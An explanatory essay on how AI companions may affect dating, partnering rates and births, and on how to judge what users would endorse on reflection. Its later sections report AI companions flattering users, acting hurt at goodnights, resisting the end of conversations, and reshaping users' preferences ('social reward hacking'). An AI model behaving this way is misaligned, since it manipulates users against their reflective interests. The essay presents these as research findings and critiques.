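More single people are using AI for practical help with dating. In a survey by Match and the Kinsey Institute, 26% of single Americans used AI to enhance their dating, according to Scientific American. That was up 333% in a year, which implies about 6% the year before. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) reports that people most often ask chatbots to draft messages to possible matches or interpret the replies. One 36-year-old woman used them to start conversations on dating apps, which she found harder than talking in person.

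AI users in a matchmaking company's survey reported an average of 2.9 first dates in the past year, compared with 1.4 for non-users, according to Vice's *AI flirting or digital catfishing*. AI may have helped some of them get dates, but people who use dating apps more actively also have more reason to ask AI for help and would go on more dates anyway. A fair test would randomly give some active daters an AI assistant. It should also count second dates and relationships, because a witty message written by AI could lead to a first date with someone who then finds that the sender talks quite differently.

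Using AI also carries a risk of rejection. In the same survey, 58% of singles said that using it for profiles or dating conversations was "digital catfishing", or misrepresenting oneself. One in five had stopped replying to someone they suspected of using AI. One student told ABC News that she would not answer a possible partner if she knew they were sending her AI-written messages. Another was happy with AI icebreakers but would see longer use as a "small red flag".

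Coaching people to find their own words may avoid some of this suspicion. Scientific American describes a Hinge tool that encourages users to give better answers to profile questions without writing the answers for them.

### Whether singles would date a companion user

Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, surveyed about 1,000 single Americans aged 18 to 39 in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*. Two in five said they would refuse to date someone who used a companion app, including 51% of women aged 18 to 24. Companion use could therefore make it harder to find a partner even if the user stayed just as interested in dating.

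People do not always act on such preferences. Someone who rejects companion users in a survey may feel differently after a few good dates with one. Users can also hide their use, which avoids immediate rejection but may cause a worse argument later. The question did not distinguish between having an AI girlfriend and having tried an app for fun, and many users are closer to the second. Among the 12% of 18- to 24-year-olds who had tried a companion app in the past three months, 45% gave boredom or entertainment as a reason and 38% wanted genuine connection.

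Singles were more open to AI as an assistant. Although 47% viewed AI in romantic contexts negatively, 64% could see it helping them with dating. Axios reported the 64% as singles who say AI already helps them with profiles and conversations, but Match Group had asked about possible help. Support for specific tasks was much lower, with 27% choosing help with a profile and 24% help with planning a date. Match Group has a commercial interest in these results, since AI companions could compete with its dating apps and AI assistants could become features of them.

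### How to find out which comes first

The most informative study of single people would recruit those who want to try a companion and randomly give half of them access to one. The other half would get a different app that takes about as much time, such as a word game. Researchers would follow everyone for at least a year, including those who stopped using their app, and would count dates and new relationships and measure loneliness. They would need many participants, because only some single people find a lasting partner in a given year. A third group could use a chatbot that only coaches people for dating, to show whether any benefit depends on the AI romance.

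To test how companions affect couples, researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of existing users in relationships to stop using them for several months, much as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants for two weeks. Assigning people to begin a secret AI romance would be unethical. Both partners should answer questions about the relationship separately, since a user may feel more satisfied while their partner feels neglected. If the couples in which someone stopped became more stable than the others, companions were probably doing harm.

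Having people stop using companions would not show why they started. To find out, researchers could recruit couples before either partner had used a companion and survey them every month. If relationships usually deteriorated before the first chat, unhappiness was probably leading people to companions. If they deteriorated only afterwards, it would be more likely that companions had harmed them, though a job loss or a new baby could still have caused both the companion use and the deterioration.

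## Estimating the effect on how many people find partners

Even a good trial would mainly show how companions affect its participants. A forecast for a whole population also depends on how many people use companions, how long they use them, and what happens to the people those users might otherwise have dated. Nobody has measured all of this, so any forecast rests partly on guesses. A worked example can show which guesses affect the forecast most.

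### How a companion could change a user's chances

A companion could change a single person's partnering rate (their chance per year of entering a lasting relationship) by taking up time. Judging from the time diaries, half an hour a day with a companion might replace 6 to 9 minutes with other people. Americans aged 15 to 24 socialize in person for about 35 minutes a day, so a young user who chats that much might lose between a sixth and a quarter of that time. A typical user of romantic AI chats far less and would lose about 5%.

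A companion can also affect whom the user accepts, by making being single more pleasant. Suppose a woman rates the men she meets from 0 to 100, with the ratings spread evenly, and would settle down with anyone above 80. If a companion makes her evenings alone nicer and she raises her minimum to 84, the share of men she would accept falls from 20% to 16%. She then finds partners at a rate one fifth lower, even though she goes on just as many dates. This isn't necessarily bad for her, since even before she had the companion, she only slightly preferred the men she now turns down to being alone.

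Yanagimoto (2026), in *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility*, estimated how much improvements in leisure technology have discouraged marriage in Japan, using a model in which two people marry only if both prefer it to staying single. In the model, leisure technology alone lowers the share of people who marry by only about half a percentage point. It explains about 5% of the fall in marriage and 28% of the fall in fertility. Adding women's rising relative wages and changing norms about housework raises those figures to 21% and 73%.

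Married people also enjoy better games, which limits how much games can discourage marriage. An AI companion may add more to single life than to married life, because a spouse already provides affection and may object to a rival. Companions could therefore discourage marriage more than games do.

Some users say in interviews that an AI companion raised their expectations of people, while others say it gave them confidence or social skills. Higher expectations would make users choosier even if they found single life no more appealing than before, and better social skills could make their first dates more likely to lead to second ones.

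These effects multiply. If a user spends 10% less time meeting people, accepts 20% fewer of those they meet and is 10% more likely to be accepted, their partnering rate falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.79 of what it was. The example below combines these effects into one number, called effective search, which is 1 for someone who doesn't use a companion.

### A worked example

Every input here is an assumption. Suppose single people have a partnering rate of 10% a year, which stays constant for ten years, and count everyone who finds a partner in that time, even if they later separate. The share who find one is:

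1 − exp(−0.1 × 10) = 63%

exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Suppose 15% of single men and 15% of single women use companions throughout the ten years, and that these users' effective search falls by 30%, to 0.7.

If people's chances depend only on their own search, users' partnering rate falls to 7% a year, and 50% of them find a partner. Non-users stay at 63%. Overall, about 61% of people find a partner (0.85 × 63% + 0.15 × 50%).

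But a man who goes to a party to meet someone will do worse if fewer women turn up. If meetings need effort from both sides, a person's rate is:

10% × their own search × the average search of the people they could date

Average search effort is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.955, so the rate at which non-users find partners falls to 9.55% a year and the rate for users falls to about 6.7%. After ten years, 62% of non-users and 49% of users have found a partner, or about 60% overall. Each non-user's chance of finding a partner falls by less than 2 percentage points, but non-users are so numerous that they make up about 40% of the additional people left without one.

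The table also shows what happens if companions instead make users 30% more successful, and if all the users are men. The last row assumes that 30% of men and no women use companions, which keeps the number of users the same, and that everyone is looking for someone of the other sex.

| Assumption | Users who find a partner | Non-users who find a partner | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companions | | 63% | 63% |
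| Users search 30% less, only own search matters | 50% | 63% | 61% |
| Users search 30% less, both sides' search matters | 49% | 62% | 60% |
| Users 30% more successful, only own search matters | 73% | 63% | 65% |
| Users 30% more successful, both sides' search matters | 74% | 65% | 66% |
| All users are men and search 30% less, both sides' search matters | 50% | Men 63%, women 60% | 60% |

When all the users are men, the total hardly changes, but women lose about 3 points even though none of them uses a companion. Men who don't use one lose nothing, because women are searching as hard as before. The assumption that only one's own search matters can't hold in this case, because it implies that women find partners faster than men, although every new couple needs one of each.

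A companion could reduce the time users spend searching for a partner and make them better at it. To make up for a 30% cut in search time, it would have to raise their success per hour of searching by 43%, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1.

The calculation assumes that new singles keep the mix of users and non-users constant. Without them, users would make up a growing share of those still single, which would lower the two-sided total by about 0.2 points.

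### Whether a smaller dating pool hurts everyone else

Some people worry that if companion users stop dating, everyone else will have fewer people to choose from and find it harder to meet someone. Botticini and Siow (2008), in *Are there Increasing Returns in Marriage Markets?*, tested whether people in larger marriage markets are more likely to marry. People who want to marry may move to big cities, so for 248 American cities in 2000, the researchers predicted the number of young adults from the number of children living there 20 years earlier. They also studied Tuscany in 1427 and China in 1982, where few people moved to find a spouse.

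They found no evidence in any of the three places that a larger market raised marriage rates. Even at the top of their range for the United States, doubling a city's population would raise its marriage rate by less than half a percent. Two rough measures of match quality, the share of young children living with two parents and the schooling of 16-year-olds, did not improve with city size either.

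So if equal numbers of men and women leave the dating pool entirely, those who remain may do about as well as before. The harm to others comes mainly from users who stay in the pool but make little effort. Suppose 15% of singles lose all interest in finding a partner. If they delete their dating profiles, 63% of the others still find someone within ten years. If they keep their profiles but never agree to meet, they waste other people's effort and the figure falls to 57%. City averages may also hide harm in very small dating markets, such as the one for gay people in a rural area, where losing a few possible partners could matter a lot.

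*Nonparametric Estimation of Matching Efficiency and Elasticity in a Marriage Agency Platform* (Otani, 2025) provides some evidence that the number of engagements depends on both how many women and how many men are searching. It uses monthly records from Japan's largest marriage agency network, where more than 10,000 members a year get engaged. When the number of women searching rose by 1%, engagements rose by 0.5% to 1.2%. When the number of men rose by 1%, engagements often rose by more than 1%.

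These results weakly favour the two-sided version of the example. Otani measured how many members were active rather than how hard each one tried, and the agency's fees and checks keep out casual daters. The method also assumes that doubling the numbers on both sides would exactly double engagements. If it did, the two percentages would add up to 1, but they often add up to more.

### The inputs that matter most

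For small changes, a simple formula gives the approximate fall in the share of people who find a partner:

Fall ≈ k × s × c × RT × exp(−RT)

Here s is the share of singles using companions at any one time, c is the cut in their effective search, R is the partnering rate and T is the number of years. k is 1 if only a person's own search matters and 2 if both sides' search matters. With the example's inputs, the formula gives falls of 1.7 and 3.3 points, slightly less than the full calculation gives.

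The partnering rate has only a modest effect on this estimate. Over ten years, a rate of 10% a year gives the largest fall, because it maximizes the last part of the formula. With k at 2, the fall would be 2.7 points at a rate of 5% and 2.4 points at 20%. The actual rate varies greatly with age. *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* (Rosenfeld, 2025) cites a health survey in which 32% of American women aged 20–24 had had a new sexual partner in the past year, compared with 8% of those aged 40–44. Few of these relationships would have lasted. Among new couples together for less than two months, 60% broke up within a year.

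The share of users matters much more, because doubling it roughly doubles the effect. The example's 15% matches the share of young Americans in relationships whom Willoughby and colleagues found to use romantic AI regularly, but nobody has established that single people use it at the same rate. If 5% of singles used companions, the two-sided total would be 62% rather than 60%. The share should include only current users, not everyone who has ever tried a companion. If 15% of singles each used one for two of the ten years, only 3% would be using one at any given time, and the effect would be about a fifth as large.

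The change in users' search for partners is the least certain input. Even its direction is unknown, and no study has measured it in single people over a year or more. A 30% cut is larger than the diary estimates imply for half an hour of use a day, so using that figure means assuming that companions also make users choosier or less interested in dating.

### The dispute between Sotala and Leventov

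Two writers disagreed about this missing number in 2023. Kaj Sotala, who worked for a company developing coaching chatbots, defended chatbot romance. Roman Leventov argued that AI partners would harm society, and estimated about a 75% chance that the damage would be comparable to that of unregulated social media.

Sotala questions the idea that loneliness drives people to date. Someone can be so lonely that trying seems pointless, or so desperate that they put people off. If a chatbot eased the worst of that loneliness, rejection would be less frightening. Feeling supported could also make people more patient with a human partner, and Sotala mentions a man who treated his wife better after receiving unconditional support from a chatbot. For people who have given up on dating or keep ending up with abusive partners, a chatbot might be better than the alternatives.

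Leventov describes a man between 16 and 25 who struggles to get dates, perhaps only because he is shy or has acne. He falls for an AI girlfriend and stops looking for anyone else. After a year he ends the relationship, then takes another six months to feel ready to date. The women he meets seem dull and unreliable compared with the AI, and after several failed attempts he goes back to a companion that has become even more appealing. He is fairly content, but sad that he won't have children.

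By the example's formula, a lasting change in what the man wants would hurt his chances much more than the lost time. If he stops searching for 18 months and then returns to a normal partnering rate, his chance of finding someone within ten years falls from 63% to 57%. If the experience also halves his rate for the remaining eight and a half years, his chance falls to 35%. The same formula applies to Sotala's argument. If relief from loneliness doubled a hopeless person's partnering rate from 3% to 6%, their ten-year chance would rise from 26% to 45%.

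Sotala and Leventov also disagree about whether people can love a companion without giving up on human partners. Sotala compares companions to pets and to the characters novelists invent, which people can love while still dating and marrying. Leventov replies that pet owners still look for a partner, but people in love usually don't look for anyone else. Sotala answers that no representative study shows what people who fall in love with an AI usually do. Many societies have also allowed people more than one spouse, which suggests that romantic exclusivity is partly cultural.

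Some people stay in bad relationships because they dread being alone, and a companion could make it easier for them to leave. This is a reply to one objection to Sotala, that people can already leave and be single, so they don't need a companion to escape. A companion could equally lead someone to leave a relationship that was only going through a bad year. Both sides are describing a better alternative to being in a relationship, and they disagree mainly about which relationships it would prevent or end.

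Leventov thinks companies will not encourage users to date because they earn money from continued subscriptions. Sotala expected competition to favour chatbots that were good for their users, since switching chatbots is far easier than leaving a social network. He became more pessimistic in 2025, after many users praised a version of ChatGPT that flattered them excessively. People might sincerely believe such a chatbot was good for them.

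Research so far gives each of them some support. *Life Satisfaction, Loneliness, and Depressivity in Consistently Single Young Adults* used German and British surveys that follow the same people over time to study young adults who had never had a relationship. Those with lower well-being were less likely to start one, ScienceBlog reports. This fits Sotala's account of hopelessness, but it would help his case only if companions improved well-being for long enough, which the month-long trials do not show. It also means that companion users might find partners less often than others simply because they were unhappier to begin with.

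Leventov's story resembles what some users describe in interviews, but others left their AI partner within months and made friends or started dating. Guingrich and Graziano found no lasting fall in people's desire for company after three weeks with Replika, though probably few of their participants fell in love with it. The evidence does not justify Leventov's 75% figure, but it can't rule out serious harm to the minority who become deeply attached.

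### People with poor prospects of finding a partner

In parts of China, a preference for sons has left many more men than women. If a town has 115 single men and 100 single women, and everyone wants one partner of the other sex from the town, at least 15 men will stay single. Better profiles or more confidence can change which men stay single, but can't bring the number below 15. For these men, an AI companion may replace watching videos late at night rather than a marriage.

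Companions might then reduce loneliness without reducing the number of couples. If 10 men stopped searching, there would still be 105 men for 100 women. But the men who withdraw may not be the ones who would have stayed single anyway. A 20-year-old can't know whether he would eventually find a partner, and may give up too early. Women would also have less choice, and might prefer some of the men who had left to those who remained.

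Poor prospects can be temporary, as in Leventov's story, or last for life. An unemployed man may find a partner after he gets a job. A widow in her eighties has far fewer men her own age to meet, and may not want to marry again. Leventov would let people over 30 use AI partners, and younger people too if a psychotherapist recommended it, for example because a disability made finding a partner very unlikely. His rule would still exclude many lonely young adults to prevent a harm that nobody has yet measured.

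### Births are a separate question

Fewer couples would probably mean fewer births, but how many fewer depends on the country. In Japan, only 2.4% of births in 2020 were outside marriage (Yanagimoto), so a fall in marriage there would affect births more directly than in countries where many unmarried people have children. One reply to Leventov is that people with AI lovers could still raise children with a friend. Some people already do this, but it would have to become far more common to make up for a large fall in the number of couples.

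In the two-sided example, 83% of singles find a partner within 20 years, compared with 86% without companions. So some of those who miss out in the first ten years find someone later, but that may be too late for some women to have a child.

AI could also change births without affecting romance. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, describes four ways this might happen, and companions are not among them:

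- AI will change jobs and pay, which affect whether people can afford a family. It could also reduce housework. In a survey Adserà cites, 65 AI researchers in Britain and Japan estimated that machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks within a decade, though only 28% for care.
- Fertility clinics use AI to choose embryos, which could help more people have children, but mainly those who can afford treatment.
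- Dating apps use algorithms to suggest partners, and Adserà expects these to pair people with similar education more often. Ershov and colleagues found that desktop dating sites had the opposite effect, while mobile apps increased sorting by race.
- Social media feeds influence when people think they should have children and how hard they expect parenthood to be.

Many of these effects could be positive or negative. For instance, monitoring software could let a mother work from home or keep her working all evening.

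Birth rates were also falling long before AI companions became popular. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, attribute the decline to "shifting priorities": norms about work and leisure are changing, and parenthood is becoming less central to adult life. Married couples may not want children, so a government that discouraged AI romance to raise births could fail even if more people paired up. By July 2026 China had introduced rules to curb emotional dependence on chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions Because Not Enough Babies Are Being Born*, links the rules to low birth rates.

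### How the forecast could fail, and what would show it early

The most likely mistake is to overlook selection. If users were already finding partners at a rate of 7% before they downloaded a companion app, the estimated effect in the example should be zero, not a 30% cut.

A forecast can also be wrong because people adapt. If more men stay at home, women might ask friends for introductions or join more clubs. Companions will change too. In 2023, Leventov expected lifelike avatars, human-sounding voices and long memories within two or three years. Some companions now have good voices and memories, so studies of older versions may understate how attached people become. Some of the damage would also take years to appear if neglected relationships fade gradually, as in the model by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo.

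Marriage statistics would reveal a problem late, since couples often date for years before they marry. Official surveys can also miss changes in dating, because they record whether people are married or living together but not whether they have a boyfriend or girlfriend. Rosenfeld found that the share of American adults with no romantic or sexual partner rose from 18.9% in 2017, before the pandemic, to 24.3% in 2022, an increase of more than 10 million people. The rise attracted little notice as a result. Most of it came from people forming fewer new relationships rather than from breakups or deaths.

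Companions would probably have a smaller effect than the pandemic. In the two-sided example, the share of single adults would eventually rise from 18.9% to a little over 20% if couples kept breaking up at the same rate. Rosenfeld's 2022 survey of 1,722 people has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it could easily miss such a change. Larger surveys, such as the Census data behind NCFMR's *Age Variation in Singlehood from Young Adulthood to Midlife, 2025*, can detect smaller changes, but they can't show whether people living apart are dating.

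A better early sign would be a fall in the share of singles who have recently met someone new. Rosenfeld's surveys already ask single people whether they have met anyone for dating, romance or sex in the past year. Researchers could add a question about companion use and follow the same people over time. If new users began meeting fewer people than similar non-users, companions would probably be taking time or interest away from dating. If they met just as many people but started fewer relationships, they would probably have become choosier. If non-users also began having trouble finding partners, particularly where companion use had grown fastest, the harm would be spreading beyond users.

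## Deciding what users would endorse on reflection

To judge companions by their users' own standards, we have to decide which of the users' wishes count. Knowing how many users will find partners would not show whether companions are good for them, because a man might stay single and be glad of it, or marry and still regret the hundreds of evenings he spent with a chatbot first.

A woman might open a companion app at 11 p.m. for a quick chat, still be talking at 2 a.m., and wish the next morning that she had gone to bed. In *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) asked people when they turned to chatbots for company or support. The usual answer was "When I'm alone", often late at night.

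A person's reflectively endorsed interests are what they would want for themselves when informed, calm and thinking about their life as a whole. The woman's phone records three hours of chatting, which suggests that she likes it, but she says she wants to stop by midnight. Neither fact settles what she would want on reflection. She might notice that tiredness has made her cancel on friends four times this month, and decide to stop at ten. Or she might realize that the chats keep her from calling a former boyfriend who treated her badly, and decide that they are worth some lost sleep.

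### Wanting to have a desire

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. The woman's wish to keep chatting is a first-order desire, while her wish to be someone who puts the phone down is a second-order desire. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains how second-order desires differ from second-order volitions, using Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to feel a craving, to understand her patients better, without wanting to act on it. A second-order volition is stronger, because it is a wish for a particular desire to move you to act. Frankfurt calls someone a "wanton" if they have no such volitions and don't care which desire they act on.

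Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thought he lacks free will because his will is not the one he wants. The woman at 2 a.m. is in a milder version of this position. The willing addict is happy with his craving, but Scanlon explains that he lacks free will too, since it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him. Similarly, a man who says he is content to chat all night may be right, but his contentment doesn't show that he could stop if he changed his mind.

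The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that Frankfurt had not explained why second-order volitions should have special authority. They are only more desires, so we could ask whether the person endorses them too, and so on without end. The woman's wish to chat less might come from embarrassment about talking to a machine, which she would reject if she thought about it. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* recounts that Frankfurt later conceded that his answer, a "decisive commitment" to one desire, was "terribly obscure". His distinction still helps us find conflicts within a person, but it can't settle which side is right.

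### What an informed person would want

Other philosophers think that what is good for a person is getting what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* goes through versions of this view, each of which fixes a fault in the one before. If only present desires count, a furious teenager who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would be better off doing so. If we instead add up satisfied desires over a whole life, then taking up a drug imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit would improve your life. The drug is free and always available. It gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. By the same reasoning, an app that made people crave a nightly chat and then supplied it would improve their lives.

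Giving priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole solves the problem of the addictive drug, since most people don't want to be addicts. But a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may choose to stay only because he can't imagine being a gardener. The informed-desire account addresses this by defining the best life as the one a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Someone who has had an AI partner since the age of 15 and never dated may be in the monk's position.

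Critics raise two main objections. One is that an informed person could still want something that seems worthless. A brilliant mathematician, for example, might want above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be best for her. Others conclude that wanting things can't make them good, since we want them because we think they are good.

The other objection is that nobody can say what a fully informed person would want. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Someone who knew what every possible life was like might be so different from the woman with the phone that we could learn little about her good from their wishes. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies by defending informed preferences instead of ideal ones. Ideal preferences require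 complete information and unlimited mental powers, while informed preferences require accurate information about the available options and reasonable consistency. The amount of information required can vary with the person and the choice.

The weaker standard suits companions. The woman should know how late she usually stays up, what she has been missing and how similar users have fared, but she doesn't need to know what every life is like. Fumagalli also notes that the question is what an informed person would want for their actual self. A confident version of a shy man might love big parties but would probably advise the real man to start by having coffee with one colleague.

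### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a company that sincerely wants to help its users can harm them by giving them more of whatever they use most. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

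In their model, an impulsive self and a deliberating self share one user. The deliberating self decides whether to open the app and looks ahead when doing so. After each item, the impulsive self may grab the next one before the deliberating self can act. Kleinberg and colleagues had posts and videos in mind, but an item could equally be one exchange with a companion. The model has four quantities:

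- v is the average value of an exchange to the deliberating self.
- W is what the same time would be worth spent on something else, such as sleep.
- q, or "span", is the chance after each exchange that the deliberating self still has something to gain from another.
- p, or "moreishness", is the chance that an exchange hooks the impulsive self into another.

A session has two phases. At first the user is getting something she wants. This lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average, each worth v − W after subtracting what else she could have done. Then she has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on for another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average. These give her nothing and cost her W each. Adding the phases gives:

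Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to invented versions of a companion, with W set at 1.

| Version | v | q | p | Exchanges | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Worth talking to for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slower to get to the point | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Harder to leave | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
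| Much harder to leave | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Harder to leave, but also warmer | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

Three of these versions produce sessions of ten exchanges, but the user gains 10 from one, 2 from another and nothing from the third. A company that looked only at session length could not tell them apart. If it kept making the companion harder to leave, sessions would lengthen until p reached 0.83. Beyond that, the deliberating self would expect opening the app to leave the user worse off, so the user would stop opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. This could explain why some of the heaviest users of a product suddenly delete their accounts.

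However, moreishness is not always bad. In the last row, warmth makes the companion both more valuable and harder to leave, and the user is better off than with the original.

The model assumes that users correctly foresee how long they will stay. Someone who always expects a quick chat could keep opening an app that harms her. The model also assumes that the deliberating self's preferences are the person's real ones. Fumagalli discusses an objection to such assumptions, associated with the economist Robert Sugden, that psychology gives no reason to believe in a rational agent inside each of us with consistent wishes. He replies that we can identify informed preferences without assuming that such an agent exists. For example, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one option as clearly better than another if a person never chooses the second when the first is available.

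That rule doesn't settle the woman's case, because at 9 p.m. she would choose an early night and at 1 a.m. she chooses to chat. Bernheim would discount a choice that rests on a factual mistake, such as thinking it is still midnight. If she makes no such mistake, his method doesn't determine which choice is better for her. The two-selves model is therefore useful for showing that use and benefit can diverge, but it doesn't prove that the 9 p.m. self is right.

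### Socioaffective alignment

Kleinberg and colleagues also treat users as unchanging, which is less realistic for a companion that someone talks to for years. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers must account for how an AI and its user influence each other. Researchers working on ordinary AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act on human goals, often assume that those goals already exist and don't change. In a relationship, the AI can change what the user wants and how the user judges the AI. Socioaffective alignment means fitting an AI to human goals while allowing for this influence.

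The danger they describe is "social reward hacking". Reward hacking is when an AI scores well on its objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. A companion could do this through social cues, such as by flattering users to get better ratings or acting hurt when they say goodnight. Neither the company nor the chatbot has to intend this, because training can favour whatever behaviour keeps the score high.

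Kirk and colleagues describe three tensions within a single user and link each to a basic psychological need:

- **Present and future selves.** Should a companion give users what they want now, or challenge them for the sake of later benefit? Easy help can leave people feeling capable without making them so, which bears on the need for competence.
- **The self and the system.** People take advice more readily from those they feel close to. A companion could help someone become who they want to be, but it could also make choices for them that they mistake for their own, which threatens autonomy.
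- **AI and human bonds.** A companion may meet some of the need to belong, while making it harder to tolerate people who disagree or want something back. Since people often become attached to AI when their human relationships are poor, each could make the other worse.

Suppose a student has quarrelled with his flatmate. Tonight he wants to hear that he was right, but next month he may want them to still be on speaking terms. A companion that asks how the flatmate might see the quarrel would make his evening less pleasant but might make the next year better. Kirk and colleagues don't say how much present comfort to give up for future benefit. They suggest that a companion could use honest argument and evidence to persuade users to change their habits, if the users want such help.

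### When a companion changes what its user wants

One natural way to settle these questions is to ask users later whether they are glad of how things went. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement similarly: a person endorses the course their life took if, judged by their preferences at the end, their dissatisfaction with it is low enough. This standard has an advantage over satisfaction in the moment because it would count the woman's regret about staying up until 2 a.m.

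But D can fall either because the person's life has gone better or because their preferences have shifted to fit the life they got. Suppose the woman could spend the next year talking to her companion twice a week and still seeing friends, or talking to it every night and mostly losing touch with them. The table gives invented ratings out of 10.

| Who is judging | Twice a week, with friends | Every night, few friends |
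|---|---|---|
| The woman now | 8 | 3 |
| The woman after a year of twice a week | 8 | 3 |
| The woman after a year of every night | 5 | 8 |

Suppose a woman would look back and rate her life 8 out of 10 whichever of two lives she had led. We then can't use her later approval to choose between them. If the company that makes her AI companion earns more from nightly use, it could change her into someone who prefers nightly use and then truthfully report that she is satisfied.

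*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who eventually asks her AI assistant to disregard her original requests and help her order fast food. She ends up eating unhealthily without guilt, and approves of the AI's influence on her. The assistant seems aligned with "final Alice", but not with the Alice who first used it. The paper also shows that common ways of training AI resemble objectives that reward it for influencing what users want, or for keeping those wants from changing.

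There is some evidence that AI can change preferences in the way this argument requires. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, a month of personal chats made people more willing to confide in AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that relationship-seeking behaviour (warmth and other ways an AI builds a bond) can create demand for future AI companionship. Neither result shows that people stop caring about their friends.

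Friends, teachers and spouses change what we want, and we are often grateful, so a change in what a user wants is not always suspect. A rule against all influence would stop a companion from manipulating its user, but also from teaching her to tell her boyfriend when she is upset.

### Whose judgement to use

One option is to judge a companion by the wishes people had before they used it. The woman's starting preferences favour twice a week, and nothing that influences her later can change what she wrote down on the first day. But early wishes can rest on ignorance, as the monk's did. A widower who thinks that talking about grief is self-indulgent may be glad a year later that a chatbot drew him out instead of holding him to that mistaken view.

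Former users know what having an AI companion is like and no longer depend on one. But people who leave by choice were probably less happy with their companions than those who stay, so their verdict will tend to be too harsh. Others lose a companion against their will. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT's model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, people in relationships with it felt as if OpenAI was silencing their companions. Someone who is grieving may idealize what they lost. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that the effects of such disruptions are likely to vary with how and why they happen. Surveys should therefore at least separate people who quit from people whose companion changed or disappeared. Researchers could reduce the bias further by surveying users after a randomly assigned break, though a break of a few weeks may not undo a change that took years.

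A third approach requires approval from several standpoints. If we score each life in the table by the lowest rating any of the three judges gave it, twice a week gets 5 and every night gets 3, so twice a week wins. This makes it harder for a company to profit from reshaping its users, because it can't change who they were at the start. But giving the starting self a veto would also block the widower's change of heart. A gentler version would let him agree to try something for a month and then review it after several days without the companion.

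The last approach uses a list of things that make a life good, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences. On this approach, friendship stays just as valuable even if a companion makes someone want it less. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and unaware. Many people would refuse it, which supports such a list because they seem to care about more than how life feels. The comparison with companions is imperfect, though, since most users know they are talking to software.

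Critics usually call such lists élitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which listed goods benefit people only if they also want or enjoy them. This is more respectful, but it brings back the original problem, because a companion could then make friendship no longer good for someone by removing their desire for it.

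The most defensible rule combines these approaches. A companion should start by following the user's informed wishes, and later wishes should be able to change what it does, with most weight on those expressed after time away. A list of goods can then help identify cases to examine. If a contented user has lost touch with everyone they knew, that is a reason to look at how it happened, but not to overrule them. It would count against the companion if the change depended on influence the user would reject once they noticed it, such as being made to feel guilty about logging off.

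### People who prefer an AI partner

The hardest case for any such rule is someone who meets its conditions and still chooses a companion over people. For example, a twice-divorced man of 50 might read about the risks and calmly decide that he would rather have an AI partner than date again. Chen and Hiniker found that some users valued having a one-sided relationship because it let them focus almost entirely on their own needs. They ask whether users need what they want, and worry that people who get used to this may find compromising with other people less worthwhile.

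Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Even if the man's life would be better with a human partner, that doesn't give anyone the right to push him towards one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can hold demanding views about what makes a life good and still oppose all interference in how others live. Some participants in *Large Language Lovers* had written detailed instructions to shape their companion's personality, and saw the company's restrictions as the threat to their relationship. But participants also mentioned companions that resisted changing the topic or ending a conversation. So a company that wants to avoid interfering with users' choices also has to make sure its companions don't interfere with them.

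*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the psychologist Paul Bloom, makes a broader case for companions. The four authors set aside whether AI can feel empathy and ask whether its expressions of empathy help people. Humans tire of empathizing and favour their own group, but ChatGPT showed neither tendency in the authors' informal tests. They insist that users must know they are talking to AI. They also concede that tireless sympathy could make ordinary friends seem cold, and that a chatbot might encourage bad behaviour by sympathizing with it.

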